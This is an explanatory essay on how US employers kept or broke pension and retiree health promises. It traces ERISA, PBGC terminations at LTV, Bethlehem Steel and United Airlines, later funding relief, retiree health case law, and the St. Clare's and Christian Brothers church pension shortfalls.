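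Employees had some reason to expect more than their contracts required. Shleifer and Summers cite research showing that most defined-benefit plans raised pensions after the inflation of the late 1970s, though no contract obliged them to. Share prices also rose when companies announced that they were removing surplus pension assets. If investors had already thought of that money as belonging to shareholders, the news should have had little effect. Shleifer and Summers conclude that the market had expected managers to use the surplus as employees trusted them to. Another possible explanation is that investors were simply glad to see companies get cash.

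Sponsors left most of the surplus in place, which fits the idea that existing managers felt bound by implicit promises. But Fung and Chan explain this reluctance without relying on trust. They treat the surplus as another kind of option, a call, which can be worth more to a sponsor that waits. The reversions show that a sponsor could profit from disappointing its workers while meeting every legal obligation to them, but they are weaker evidence that loyalty had been holding managers back.

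### Underfunding as a bargain

The economist Richard Ippolito argued in 1985 that an underfunded pension could be a rational bargain, whereas the explanations above all treat it as a promise at risk. Once a company has built a factory, its union can threaten to strike and demand most of the return on the investment, which is the danger that Klein and colleagues describe. Members who are owed unfunded pensions would lose money if the company failed, which gives the union a reason to limit its demands. Both sides might therefore prefer underfunding to full funding, though workers would presumably want higher wages or benefits in return for the risk.

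Wooten objects that the termination clauses in actual plans do not fit this model. A bond restrains only people who can lose it. Under Studebaker's clauses, workers over 60 stood to lose little because they would be paid first, and workers under 40 had no vested pensions to lose. The theory fits the roughly 4,000 vested workers in between much better. The South Bend local did side with management over Packard in 1958, but its members also had jobs to protect. It is also hard to call the arrangement a bargain when many workers believed the company had guaranteed their pensions.

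### Why distress weakens a company's reasons to keep its word

A promise can be self-enforcing if the company expects to lose more by breaking it than it would gain. Suppose workers' trust saves an employer $10 million a year in wages and turnover, and breaking its pension promises would save $50 million once. If the employer is sure to survive and discounts the future at 5 percent a year, that trust is worth $200 million. With a 20 percent chance of closing each year, it is worth only $32 million, less than the $50 million gained by breaking the promises. Once the annual risk of closing exceeds about 12.5 percent, the employer gains more by breaking the promises than by keeping them, even if its managers are the same people and just as sincere as before.

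Financial distress makes future business less likely, so a firm has less reason to keep its promises for the sake of repeat dealing. When Studebaker closed its South Bend factory, it no longer needed to attract workers there with the promise of a pension. Shleifer and Summers similarly argue that after a large, permanent fall in demand, a company's reputation may no longer be worth enough to make it keep its implicit promises.

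They also think economists rely too much on reputation to explain honesty. People leave tips in restaurants they will never visit again, and some managers will keep a promise because they made it. That kind of honesty can survive a bad year, but it depends on the particular managers, and a struggling company is likely to replace them.

When a company breaks its word, part of the cost can fall on other employers, because workers elsewhere may see what happened and ask for more pay up front or for explicit contracts. The company has no reason to count that cost when it decides whether to keep a promise.

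Also, a broken promise hurts a firm's reputation only if people notice it and know whom to blame. Assigning blame is harder in a crisis, because a company that cannot pay and one that would rather not can give the same explanation. Pension underfunding is especially easy to miss, and the managers who chose optimistic assumptions may have retired by the time the money runs out.

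## What did US pension law change, and how did steelmakers and airlines still shed their plans?

In 1974, Congress passed ERISA, which took much of the discretion over pensions away from employers. An employer that offered a plan had to follow rules on who earned a pension, how quickly to fund it and who paid if the money ran out. Over the next three decades, steelmakers and airlines still left the federal insurer with billions of dollars in unfunded pensions, and some of the largest had obeyed the funding rules until they went bankrupt.

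### What ERISA required in 1974

Before ERISA, people could spend much of their working lives with one employer and leave without a pension. According to government figures cited in Business Insurance, a trade publication, as many as half of employer plans required at least 15 years of service. ERISA let employers choose among several vesting schedules, and the most popular gave workers a full right to their pension after ten years. Congress shortened the wait to five years in 1986. A 39-year-old with 20 years at Studebaker got nothing in 1964, but would have had a vested pension under ERISA.

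Because a vested claim on an empty fund is worth little, the law also set minimum contributions. Each year the sponsor had to pay for the pensions its workers earned that year, plus an installment on any past-service liability. It could no longer pay only the interest on that liability. It had 30 years to pay off most of these debts, or 40 if they dated from before ERISA. But Studebaker was already on a 30-year schedule when its factory closed, so this rule would not have saved its plan.

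The law made anyone who controlled a pension fund a fiduciary, with a legal duty to act prudently and only in the members' interests. A defined-benefit fund could put no more than 10 percent of its assets into the sponsoring company's shares and property, which limited how far the company could finance itself with its workers' pensions. Plans also had to give members a readable summary of their terms and file yearly financial reports with the government. Better disclosure might have shown Studebaker's workers that the company had promised only to pay into the fund.

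The biggest change was insurance through the PBGC, which Congress modeled on the agency that insures bank deposits. At first, every sponsor paid a premium of one dollar a year per member, however weak the company or its fund. The PBGC only partly covered benefit increases less than five years old, because otherwise a failing company and its union could have agreed on a large increase and left the insurer to pay for it.

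ERISA also let the PBGC claim up to 30 percent of the sponsoring company's net worth. Studebaker's workers had no such claim on their employer.

### Closing the exit for healthy companies

Because of that cap, a healthy company with a large shortfall could save money by ending its plan. EBRI's *HR3930 The Single Employer Pension Plan Amendments Act of 1983*, a statement from an employee-benefits research institute, warned that adverse selection was inevitable as long as sponsors had this choice, meaning that the insurer would tend to receive the plans that cost it most.

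A company could also sell a subsidiary along with its pension debts. In 1977 International Harvester sold Wisconsin Steel, which had badly underfunded pensions, to a much smaller company, and the mill closed three years later. The potential losses were large but concentrated in a few plans. Congress's auditing agency reviewed 14,500 plans and found that more than 2,300 were underfunded, by over $18 billion in total (GAO 1986). Of those, 275 plans accounted for more than 90 percent of the shortfall.

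Congress responded with the Single-Employer Pension Plan Amendments Act of 1986. Under the U.S. Code's *Section 1341 termination of single employer plans*, a sponsor can now end a plan in only two ways, and must give at least 60 days' notice of either. A standard termination requires the plan to have enough money for everything it owes. If it doesn't, the sponsor must qualify for a distress termination by meeting one of four tests:

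- The company is liquidating in bankruptcy.
- It is reorganizing in bankruptcy, and the court finds that it cannot pay its debts under a reorganization plan and stay in business afterwards unless the pension plan ends.
- It shows the PBGC that, unless the plan ends, it cannot pay its debts when they fall due and stay in business.
- It shows the PBGC that its pension costs have become unreasonably burdensome solely because its workforce has shrunk.

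Every company in the sponsor's corporate group must meet one of these tests, though not necessarily the same one. This prevents a rich parent from shedding a plan by putting it in a poor subsidiary and letting the subsidiary fail. Studebaker would probably not have qualified, because it owned profitable businesses when it closed its Indiana factory. The 1986 law also let the PBGC pursue a seller if a main purpose of the sale was to escape pension debts and the plan ended within five years.

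The PBGC can also end a plan on its own initiative, which the Congressional Research Service's *The Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation and Single-Employer Plan Terminations* calls an involuntary termination. The grounds include missed minimum contributions and the risk that the PBGC's eventual loss will grow unreasonably if the plan continues. The sponsor doesn't have to meet the distress tests for an involuntary termination.

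The distress tests stopped healthy companies from handing underfunded plans to the insurer, the PBGC, but bankrupt and struggling companies had caused most of its losses. In 1987 GAO reviewed 23 employers that had made large claims on the PBGC in the preceding years and concluded that 18 of them, responsible for 96 percent of the group's claims, would probably have met the new tests. The PBGC had recovered, or expected to recover, only 14 percent of the 23 employers' claims. Congress made sponsors liable for the full amount in 1987, but the PBGC was usually treated like a bankrupt company's other unsecured creditors, so a larger claim against the company often brought in little more money.

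### LTV tries to keep its pensions at the insurer's expense

LTV, a large steelmaker, filed for bankruptcy in July 1986 with three pension plans that were soon almost $2.3 billion short. The PBGC insured about $2.1 billion of that. LTV wanted to end the plans but couldn't do so itself, because two of them came from contracts with the United Steelworkers, and a sponsor may not end a plan in breach of a union contract. The PBGC could end them, and LTV told the agency that it could no longer fund them in full.

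The agency had reason to act quickly because LTV expected to close more plants, which would entitle many workers to special shutdown pensions and could add $300 million to $700 million to what the plans owed. In January 1987 the PBGC ended the plans with LTV's consent.

The Steelworkers sued LTV over the benefits their members had lost. In the settlement, LTV agreed to make up much of the difference between the old pensions and what the insurer, the PBGC, would pay. If a retiree had been getting $1,000 a month and the PBGC paid $850, for example, LTV could restore the full pension for $150. LTV would save the other $850, which other employers' premiums would help cover.

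The PBGC called these arrangements "follow-on" plans and considered them an abuse of the insurance program. In September 1987 it ordered LTV to take back the original plans, citing the new arrangements and a recovery in the steel industry. LTV refused and won in two lower courts.

In *PBGC v. LTV* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the PBGC. LTV argued that only an improvement in its finances could justify restoring the plans. The Court disagreed, reasoning that workers usually resist a termination because they stand to lose benefits. If the company can replace those benefits afterwards, workers have much less reason to object, and more plans will end at the PBGC's expense. Justice Stevens dissented, arguing that the PBGC may end a plan years after the decisions that weakened the company, so workers could hardly have counted on their union to win replacement benefits.

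The majority's rule protects the insurance fund, but it can prevent a company from repairing some of the harm it has done to its workers. It also doesn't fix the company's underlying weakness. LTV took back its three plans, but in March 2002 its plan for hourly workers ended with about half the money it needed, $1.6 billion short.

### How a failing plan could look healthy

ERISA's funding rules assumed a plan would last for decades, so they allowed sponsors to spread gains and losses over time. This made contributions steadier but also concealed how quickly a plan's funding was deteriorating.

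Suppose a plan owes $10 million a year for 30 years and holds $138 million. At an interest rate of 6 percent, those payments are worth about $138 million today, so the plan is fully funded. Interest rates then drop to 5 percent, which raises the value of the payments to $154 million, and a fall in the stock market cuts the fund to $115 million. The true funding ratio is now 75 percent.

The plan could report a much higher funding ratio. It could spread the $23 million loss over five years, counting less than $5 million in the first year and reporting assets of $133 million. It could also value its liability using a four-year average of interest rates. If that average were still 5.75 percent, the reported liability would be $141 million and the funding ratio 94 percent. Sponsors generally owed an extra catch-up contribution only when the reported ratio fell below 90 percent, so this plan's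 sponsor would not owe one.

A sponsor could then use a credit balance to avoid ordinary contributions as well. If it paid more than the minimum, or its investments did better than expected, it earned a credit to use in place of cash in later years. The credit kept its value and earned interest even if the investments behind it collapsed. GAO's *Private Pensions* (2005) gives the example of a sponsor that contributes an extra $1 million and loses all of it in the market, but can still use the $1 million credit to reduce its next contribution.

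Bethlehem Steel did this on a large scale. The figures below, from GAO, are in millions of dollars.

| Year | Credits available | Charges the company had to meet | Cash it contributed | Credit balance left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 988 | 277 | 0 | 711 |
| 2001 | 789 | 281 | 0 | 508 |
| 2002 | 580 | 458 | 0 | 122 |

Bethlehem used credits to cover more than $1 billion in pension funding charges over three years and contributed no money to the plan. The 2002 charges included a catch-up contribution of $181 million. Bethlehem reported a funding ratio of 85.2 percent that year, but when the plan ended later in 2002, it held less than half of what it owed.

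Bethlehem's pension plan was $4.3 billion short when it was terminated. The PBGC, which insured the plan, covered $3.7 billion of that, and workers and retirees lost about $600 million. Bethlehem had paid a little over $60 million in insurance premiums. GAO puts the plan's funding ratio at termination at 48.8 percent, while *Testimony of Bradley D. Belt* (Belt, 2004), given when Belt ran the PBGC, puts it at 45 percent. GAO left out benefits that neither the PBGC nor the pension fund would pay, while the lower figure appears to include everything the plan had promised.

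Smoothing caused only part of the gap. Reported liabilities also assumed that the company would stay in business and that its workers would retire at the usual ages. When a steelmaker fails, many people claim pensions early, and there is no longer a sponsor to make up for bad investments. The reported figure was therefore least reliable for the companies most likely to default.

With smoothing, 6 of the 100 largest plans were below 80 percent funding in 2002, but 24 would have been if their assets had been valued at market prices. In the late 1990s, however, smoothing generally made plans look worse funded than they were. It also made contributions more predictable, which pension experts told GAO made employers more willing to offer defined-benefit plans. The catch-up contribution was also a weak safeguard. Only six of the largest plans owed it between 1995 and 2002, and their sponsors paid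 no cash in nearly a third of the years when they owed it.

### United Airlines and the largest default

United Airlines entered bankruptcy in December 2002 and shed its four pension plans in 2005. *Testimony of Bradley D. Belt* (2005) reports that the plans held about $7 billion against $16.8 billion in promised benefits. The PBGC took on $6.6 billion of the $9.8 billion shortfall, its largest loss up to then. Workers and retirees lost the other $3.2 billion.

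United put no cash into its pilots' plan from 2000 through 2004. The plan qualified as fully funded under the reporting rules for much of that time, and United had around $500 million in credits to draw on. At the end of 2004, the plan held half of what it owed. The ground employees' plan was reported as 104 percent funded for 2002, but by March 2005 it held 32 percent of what it owed.

| Sponsor and year of termination | Reported funding ratio | Funding ratio at termination | Insurer's loss | Workers' loss |
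|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bethlehem Steel, 2002 | 84–85% | 45–49% | $3.7 billion | About $0.6 billion |
| US Airways, 2003 and 2005 | 94% (pilots only) | 33% (pilots only) | $3.1 billion | $2.1 billion |
| United, 2005 | 72% | 42% | $6.6 billion | $3.2 billion |

United's 72 percent, from a Society of Actuaries paper, is for all its plans together after their reported funding had begun to fall.

Glenn Tilton, United's chief executive, told the Senate that the airline had done "everything required by law – and more" to protect its pensions (Tilton 2005, *Statement of Glenn F. Tilton*). The claim holds for the period before the bankruptcy, when United complied with the minimum funding rules. But United stopped contributing in the summer of 2004, after a federal board refused to guarantee a loan, and by 2005 it had missed more than $800 million in required payments.

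Tilton said that lenders would not finance United's exit from bankruptcy unless it shed the plans, and that otherwise the company and its 62,000 jobs would be lost. United and the PBGC eventually agreed that the agency would end the plans itself in return for securities in the reorganized company. As with LTV, the PBGC could carry out the largest pension terminations without the sponsor having to satisfy the distress tests.

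Estimates in GAO's *Commercial Aviation* (2005) imply that about 91 percent of United's active employees would lose some of their pensions, compared with 31 percent of its retirees. Nearly 6,900 active employees and fewer than 300 retirees would lose half or more. Pilots fared especially badly because they had large pensions and federal rules made them stop flying at 60. The insurer would pay at most $45,614 a year to someone who retired at 65, and $29,649 to someone who began collecting at 60. ERISA had greatly reduced the kind of loss that Studebaker's workers suffered, but most of the risk still fell on people who had not yet retired.

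### Could the airlines have paid more?

Airline executives blamed the shortfalls on falling share prices and interest rates. According to *Testimony of Douglas Steenland* (2005), the major airlines' plans together had $32.6 billion in assets and $32 billion in obligations at the end of 1999. Five years later, they had $29.8 billion in assets and $50.6 billion in obligations. Most of the gap therefore came from growing obligations. Lower interest rates caused part of this growth, but airlines and unions had also raised benefits. In the spring of 2002, United agreed to increase its mechanics' pensions by 45 percent, and it filed for bankruptcy that December.

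The PBGC's Belt described the danger as moral hazard, the tendency of people protected against a loss to take less care to avoid it. A weak company may offer its workers better pensions in place of higher wages. If it recovers, it can pay for them, and if it fails, the PBGC will cover part of the cost. United's deal with its mechanics fits this pattern, though the mechanics also took a risk, because the PBGC only partly insures recent benefit increases.

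Delta's chief executive, Gerald Grinstein, said in *Testimony of Gerald Grinstein* (2005) that the rules had also discouraged saving in good years. He said that both the minimum contribution and the maximum tax-deductible contribution for Delta's plans were zero in the late 1990s. This may explain Delta's conduct, but it does not excuse the whole industry. The PBGC examined 101 decisions on airline pension contributions from 1997 through 2002, and GAO reports that in 49 of them the airline paid nothing although it could have contributed. In 2000 the airlines in that review earned $4.1 billion and could have made $4.2 billion in deductible contributions, but they contributed about $136 million.

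### Did one default lead to another?

US Airways ended its pilots' plan in 2003 and its other plans in early 2005. United's plans ended within months. In June 2005, Grinstein warned the Senate of a "downward spiral" in which airlines would race to shed their pensions because courts had let competitors do it. Douglas Steenland, who ran Northwest, described a choice between following United into bankruptcy and persuading Congress to allow more time. Delta and Northwest both filed for bankruptcy on September 14, 2005.

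The timing supports their warning, but both executives were asking Congress for help and had reason to make the threat sound serious. GAO found no clear evidence that bankrupt airlines harmed their rivals by cutting fares. Pensions also accounted for only a small part of the older airlines' higher costs. These airlines spent 2.7 cents more than low-cost carriers to fly one seat one mile, and GAO attributed about 0.4 cents of that to defined-benefit plans. Dropping the plans would have saved less than that, because airlines would have had to offer something in their place.

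The airlines' immediate problem was cash. Delta expected to contribute about $275 million to its pension plans in 2005 and another $2.6 billion over the next three years. It was also losing money, and every one-cent rise in the price of a gallon of fuel added $25 million to its annual costs. For the older airlines as a group, other debts and leases would have exceeded cash reserves even without pension contributions. United's default probably added to the pressure on Delta and Northwest, but both might well have gone bankrupt anyway.

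Pension freezes spread more widely. In a freeze, workers keep the pensions they have earned but stop earning more, so the company breaks no legal promise. Delta's pilots agreed in 2004 to stop building up service in their plan. Workforce's *Delta, Northwest CEOs Appeal for Pension Relief* (2006) reports that by July 2006 Delta and Northwest, both bankrupt, had frozen their plans and were threatening to end them unless Congress gave them longer to pay. Northwest kept its frozen plans. Delta gave up its pilots' plan, which the PBGC took over at the end of 2006, but kept the plan for its other employees.

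American Airlines tried to avoid both courses. Its parent company and the unions for its pilots and flight attendants told the Senate in a joint letter that they were working together to maintain their pensions (AMR/APA/APFA, 2005). American wanted more time to pay but opposed having to freeze its plans in return. It went bankrupt in 2011 and froze the plans in 2012, but did not hand them to the insurer.

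Congress had already passed a law in 2004 that let airlines and steel companies postpone 80 percent of their catch-up contributions for two years. Six airlines used it, cutting their required payments for 2004 by about $1.3 billion. The PBGC had warned that such relief was "a dangerous gamble" because the plans might end later with even less money. United and US Airways did end their plans, although the relief can't have caused United's bankruptcy, which began before the law passed.

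The law may also have kept the PBGC from obtaining collateral from some airlines. Northwest had given the PBGC a claim on aircraft, engines, routes and airport slots in return for a $454 million funding waiver from the Internal Revenue Service. Other airlines had also applied for waivers, but they dropped their applications once Congress offered nearly the same relief.

### The Pension Protection Act of 2006

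Congress rewrote the funding rules in August 2006, and most of the changes took effect in 2008. Sponsors had to aim for full funding and generally pay off any new shortfall within seven years. They could average asset values over no more than two years, and the average had to stay within 10 percent of market value. A company whose plan was less than 80 percent funded could no longer use credits in place of cash. The law also let sponsors deduct larger contributions, to encourage saving in good years.

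The Act also limited what a poorly funded plan could promise or pay out:

- Below 80 percent funding, a sponsor generally cannot raise benefits unless it pays for the increase at once. The plan also cannot pay more than half of a member's pension as a lump sum.
- Below 60 percent, workers stop earning new benefits, and the plan cannot pay lump sums or special pensions triggered by a plant closure.

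The limit on increases targets the practice that did so much harm to Studebaker's younger workers. The lump-sum rule stops people who leave early from taking their full share out of a fund that cannot pay everyone. These limits can hurt workers, who lose future benefits because their employer contributed too little, but they also give workers a reason to press for better funding.

The limits work only if the funding ratio is accurate. United's ground employees' plan had a reported funding ratio of 104 percent in the year United raised its mechanics' pensions, so under the old measurement rules an 80 percent limit would not have stopped the increase. The tighter rules on averaging were therefore as important as the limits.

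The Act made an exception for airlines. An airline that froze its plan could take 17 years to pay off the shortfall and could value its pension liability using an interest rate of 8.85 percent. In the earlier example of $10 million a year for 30 years, that rate would reduce the liability from $154 million to $104 million. An airline that did not freeze its plan got ten years instead of the usual seven. To reduce the insurer's risk, Congress provided that if a frozen plan failed within ten years, the insurer's guarantee would stay at the level that applied when the airline took the relief.

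The airlines had originally asked for 25 years to pay off their shortfalls. According to estimates that GAO published before the Act, Delta would have owed $535 million in 2006 on a seven-year schedule and $150 million on a 25-year one.

### When Congress changed its own rules

The 2006 rules had been in force for less than a year when the financial crisis hit pension funds. Congress eased the transition to full funding in December 2008, and in 2010 it let sponsors take up to 15 years to pay off some of their shortfalls. Share prices recovered, but interest rates stayed low, which kept reported liabilities high.

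In 2012 Congress let sponsors calculate liabilities using interest rates within a band around a 25-year average, which included years when rates had been much higher. The band was supposed to widen within a year, so that current market rates would gradually matter more, but Congress kept postponing the change.

| Year of law | When the band would start to widen |
|---|---|
| 2012 | 2013 |
| 2014 | 2018 |
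| 2015 | 2021 |
| March 2021 | 2026 |
| November 2021 | 2031 |

The March 2021 law also narrowed the band and set a 5 percent floor on the average, so a plan could use a rate of at least 4.75 percent. If market rates were 3 percent, the $10 million a year in the earlier example would be worth $196 million, compared with $158 million at 4.75 percent. A plan with $150 million would then have a funding ratio of 95 percent instead of 77 percent. Its sponsor could owe far less in contributions. The sponsor could also raise benefits again, because the adjusted rates apply to most of the 2006 limits too.

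Congress extended this relief from rules meant to protect workers partly because employers were in distress and partly because it raised tax revenue in the government's budget estimates. When companies contribute less to pensions, they deduct less from their taxable income. Congress used the relief to help pay for highway programs in 2012 and 2014 and included it in a budget deal in 2015 and an infrastructure law in 2021.

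The Congressional Research Service's *Single-Employer Defined Benefit Pension* (2020) points out that funding relief does not directly reduce anyone's pension. But it may leave a plan with less money when the PBGC takes it over, and members may then lose more of the benefits that the PBGC doesn't guarantee. Sponsors of underfunded plans do pay the PBGC higher premiums, which partly compensate it for the added risk.

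Legislators, much like employers, are tempted to back away from commitments in hard times. Strict funding rules look sensible when companies can afford them but are hardest to enforce in a recession. Kydland and Prescott's argument about flood plains applies here too. If sponsors expect Congress to relax the rules whenever enough companies are in trouble, they have less reason to save for a bad year.

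But Congress had not promised to keep enforcing the same schedule, and some flexibility probably prevented some plans from being terminated. Northwest's plans and Delta's plan for its non-pilot employees survived under the longer airline schedule, and their members kept everything they had earned. A sharp rise in interest rates in 2022 also helped sponsors by reducing pension liabilities. If rates had stayed low, some of the plans whose sponsors contributed less during the years of relief would have had much larger shortfalls.

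## What happened to retirement promises the law left unprotected?

Many companies promised workers both a pension and health insurance in retirement, but ERISA required only the pension to vest and be funded. Churches and many of their affiliated schools and hospitals could offer pensions without following ERISA. These gaps make it possible to compare similar promises with and without legal protection.

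### Health insurance after retirement

Retiree health coverage matters most to people who stop work before 65, when Medicare, the federal insurance program for older Americans, usually begins. For people over 65, retiree coverage can pay some costs that Medicare doesn't.

ERISA treats retiree health coverage as a welfare benefit, not a pension, so the law's vesting and funding rules do not apply, as JD Supra's *Supreme Court Rejects Yard-Man Inference* explains. Unless a contract prevents it, an employer can spend 30 years promising a worker this coverage, set aside no money for it, and withdraw it after the worker retires.

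For a long time, employers usually recorded only what they spent on retirees' care each year, so their accounts barely showed what these promises would cost. In 1990 the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes the rules for US company accounts, told employers to record the cost of the coverage while workers were earning it. Most large companies had to comply by 1993.

Suppose a company has 1,000 workers and no retirees yet, and expects to spend $5,000 a year on each worker's care over a 20-year retirement. Ignoring interest and medical inflation, it has promised $100 million. Its accounts would show no cost under the old method, but $4 million a year under the new one if workers earned the coverage over 25 years.

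The company did not have to set that $4 million aside, and it could eliminate the expense by cutting the promised benefits. The consultancy Mercer's *The surprising impact of offering retiree medical benefits* (2025) reports that employers began closing their plans to new hires in 1993. According to GAO's *Retiree Health Benefits* (1997), the share of employers with more than 500 workers that covered early retirees fell from 46 percent in 1993 to 40 percent in 1996. GAO also cites data suggesting a decline since 1988, so the accounting rule probably sped up the decline rather than started it. Some workers may have lost coverage because the rule made the promise look expensive without making it harder to break.

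KFF, a nonprofit health policy organization, has surveyed employers every year since 1999. The figures below cover firms with at least 200 workers that offer health benefits to current staff.

| Year | Share offering retiree health coverage |
|---|---|
| 1999 | 40% |
| 2006 | 34% |
| 2016 | 24% |
| 2017 | 25% |
| 2018 | 18% |
| 2025 | 27% |
| 2026 | 25% |

The figures through 2016 come from KFF's *2016 Employer Health Benefits Survey* and the last two from KFF's *2026 Employer Health Benefits Survey*. The drop in 2018 probably came from a misunderstanding. In KFF's *Retiree Health Benefits*, the researchers say they suspected some firms were answering "no" because they had ended coverage for future retirees, even though they still covered existing ones. From 2019, the researchers told such firms to answer "yes".

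The 25 percent therefore includes employers whose new hires will never get the benefit. Mercer counted only plans open to new hires and found that, by 2023, 17 percent of employers with at least 500 workers had one for retirees too young for Medicare and 13 percent had one for retirees old enough for it.

The averages also hide wide differences between employers. In 2026, 61 percent of large public employers offered retiree coverage, compared with 11 percent of other large employers. Among firms with at least some union members, 48 percent offered it, compared with 15 percent of firms with none. ERISA doesn't apply to public employers' plans, so it can't explain why they kept the benefit. Unions may be part of the reason, and so may the fact that a city government doesn't lose customers to a rival with cheaper benefits.

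### What a contract promises when it doesn't say

Workers could still get a legal right to health coverage through a union contract. Many contracts promised retirees coverage without specifying how long it would last. When such a contract expired, the company could argue that the coverage had ended too, while retirees believed they had earned it for life.

From 1983, the federal appeals court for Michigan, Ohio, Kentucky and Tennessee tended to side with retirees. It reasoned in the case *Yard-Man* that retiree health coverage was delayed pay for past work, much like a pension. It came to presume that coverage lasted for life if, for example, a contract gave it to everyone who qualified for a pension. Other appeals courts made no such presumption, so a retiree's rights could depend on where the case was heard.

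In 2015, the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the presumption that retiree health benefits vest, in a case between the chemical company M&G Polymers and its retirees. According to SCOTUSblog's *M&G Polymers USA, LLC v. Tackett*, the justices told courts to apply ordinary contract principles. Under those principles, a company's obligations normally end when the contract does. The Court also noted that ERISA defines medical benefits separately from plans that defer income. It didn't decide whether M&G's retirees had coverage for life, and sent that question back to the lower court, as Mann (2015) explains in *Justices reject presumption of health-benefit vesting*.

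Three years later, in *CNH Industrial N. V. v. Reese* (2018), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against retirees of the equipment maker CNH. Their 1998 union contract gave health coverage to employees who retired under the pension plan. The contract had a general end date in May 2004, and no term exempted health coverage from it. The appeals court found the contract ambiguous, so it considered other evidence of what the company and union had intended and concluded that they meant the coverage to last for life. The Supreme Court held that the contract was not ambiguous and that the appeals court therefore should not have considered that evidence. If the parties had wanted coverage for life, the Court wrote, "they easily could have said so in the text."

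An employer can still be bound by a contract that clearly promises lifetime coverage. But after these rulings, retirees bear the risk of vague wording. Mercer says the accounting change treats retiree medical plans as deferred compensation, which is close to the view the Court rejected. A company could therefore have to report the coverage as a debt even though its retirees had no right to collect it.

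### Retiree coverage in bankruptcy

Retirees have more protection once their former employer is bankrupt. GAO's *Bankruptcy and Retiree Health Benefits* notes that Congress had set no comprehensive standards for retiree coverage but had acted to protect retirees of bankrupt companies. A company reorganizing under Chapter 11 needs court approval to cut retirees' health benefits. It must first present a proposal to the retirees' representative, and the court may approve only cuts that the reorganization requires.

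Since 2005, courts have also been able to restore benefits that a company cut in the 180 days before it filed for bankruptcy. A company that expects trouble can avoid this rule by cutting benefits earlier.

GAO's *Employer-Sponsored Benefits* (2007) examined 115 public companies that filed for Chapter 11 between October 2004 and October 2006. Twenty had defined-benefit pension plans; nine of these companies ended their plans, and three more had terminations pending. Eighteen offered retiree health coverage, and five of them asked a court to let them change it. So these companies ended or moved to end pensions, which had stronger legal backing, more often than they sought to change retiree health coverage.

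The sample is small, and companies that wanted to drop retiree coverage could often have done so before they went bankrupt. The consequences for retirees also differed, because the PBGC took on a $1.4 billion liability from the nine pension terminations, while no federal insurer replaces lost health coverage.

Sometimes a former employer has to pay for retirees' benefits. Many retirees of Patriot Coal, a bankrupt mining company, had spent their careers at Peabody Energy. The Congressional Research Service's *The Effect of Firm Bankruptcy on Retiree Benefits* (2015) reports that the bankruptcy court made Peabody responsible for funding a trust for their health care.

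### St. Clare's and other church pensions

A church plan is a pension plan for employees of a church or an associated organization. It is exempt from ERISA unless it opts in, and Hoodline's *St. Cloud church workers stunned by $35 million hole in pension fund* (2026) notes that it generally has no PBGC insurance unless it elects that too. Workers depend on these choices but don't make them. A 2017 Supreme Court decision allows the exemption to cover religious hospitals as well, according to Catholic Labor Network's *St Clare's Hospital Retirees Win Damages in Pension Fight*.

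St. Clare's was a Catholic hospital in Schenectady, New York. Its pension board, led by the bishop of Albany, reportedly stopped contributing to the plan in 1998 (Hiester, in *State judge orders trial in pension dispute*). When the hospital closed in 2008, the plan was badly underfunded. It collapsed in 2019, about $53.5 million short. More than 1,100 nurses, orderlies and other former employees lost some or all of their pensions.

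The retirees sued, with help from the foundation of AARP, an advocacy group for older Americans. On December 12, 2025, after more than six years, a jury awarded 1,124 of them $54.2 million, according to AARP. That is about $48,000 each.

Establishing who would pay was harder. The jury divided the fault among three former officials of the hospital or its corporation, the corporation itself and two bishops, and assigned none to the diocese. The diocese's newspaper reported this as a victory (The Evangelist's *Diocese of Albany not found liable in the St. Clare's pensioners case*). But the judge confirmed that the diocese was liable for what its employees had done (WAMC's *Judge confirms Albany Diocese's liability in St. Clare's pensioners case*, 2025). The newspaper then changed its article to say "not directly liable".

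Edward Scharfenberger, the recently retired bishop, was found 10 percent at fault, which would be $5.4 million of the award. Within days he filed for personal bankruptcy and listed assets of no more than $500,000 (*Albany's retired bishop files for personal bankruptcy*).

The diocese has been in bankruptcy since 2023. The retirees gave up their claim to punitive damages so that the judge could enter a final order sooner, and their lawyers then sought the money through the bankruptcy court (WAMC's *Plaintiffs not seeking punitive damages after reaching deal* (2025)). Survivors of sexual abuse also have claims on the diocese, which agreed to a $148 million settlement with them in March 2026 (The Evangelist (2026)). In October 2026 the diocese was preparing to appeal the pension verdict (Shellow-Lavine and Dingman's *Albany Diocese filing appeal of St. Clare's pension verdict* (2026)).

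The Christian Brothers Employee Retirement Plan, a much larger church plan that covers about 40,000 people at 180 Catholic employers, is also underfunded. It is about $800 million short and has enough assets to pay only around two-thirds of the benefits it has promised, according to Hoodline.

The plan's manager has asked employers to contribute far more. The Diocese of New Ulm, in Minnesota, puts its bill at over $2 million a year (*Christian Brothers Services Pension Plan*). It told the National Catholic Register that it could not afford this for the 25 years required (*Catholic Dioceses and Schools Confront $800 Million Pension Fund Shortfall*). At one Catholic high school in the same state, the annual contribution would almost quadruple, to $1.5 million (Star Tribune).

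Some employers are leaving the plan. The Diocese of St. Cloud arranged to move its share of the assets into its own trust, and almost 1,400 of its current and former employees face cuts averaging 42 percent, according to an organizer quoted in WJON's *St. Cloud Diocese pension concerns*. The shortfall has also left nearly 1,800 former employees of the Diocese of Fresno, which was already facing bankruptcy, without answers about their pensions (Warszawski 2026, *Already facing bankruptcy, Diocese of Fresno now grapples with lost pensions*). The 1980 law that charges employers for leaving an underfunded multi-employer plan does not cover church plans that stay outside ERISA.

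### How much difference did the law make?

The plainest difference is in who paid when a pension plan failed.

| Plan | Federal insurance | Shortfall | Share that fell on workers and retirees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studebaker, 1964 | No | About $14 million | All of it |
| Bethlehem Steel, 2002 | Yes | $4.3 billion | About 14% |
| US Airways, 2003 and 2005 | Yes | $5.2 billion | About 40% |
| United, 2005 | Yes | $9.8 billion | About 33% |
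| St. Clare's, 2019 | No | About $53.5 million | All of it, unless they collect the verdict |

If the St. Clare's retirees collect their whole award, they may end up better off than some United pilots. But they had to spend six years in court first, whereas the PBGC pays without requiring proof of fault.

Pension insurance would probably have helped the St. Clare's retirees more than ERISA's funding rules would have. The hospital reportedly contributed nothing to its plan for years, but United also went years without contributing to its pilots' plan, and the law mostly allowed it.

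It is much harder to tell whether legal backing makes employers keep more of their promises, because the cost of retiree health coverage was also harder to control than that of a pension. A pension of $1,000 a month stays at $1,000 unless the employer raises it, while the price of a promised operation can keep rising. The cost of retiree health benefits at surveyed employers rose by nearly 14 percent in 2003, according to the Los Angeles Times' *More Workers Are Likely to Retire Without Company Health Benefits*. Five years of increases at that rate would almost double the cost. Employers might therefore have abandoned health coverage more often than pensions even if the law had treated both alike.

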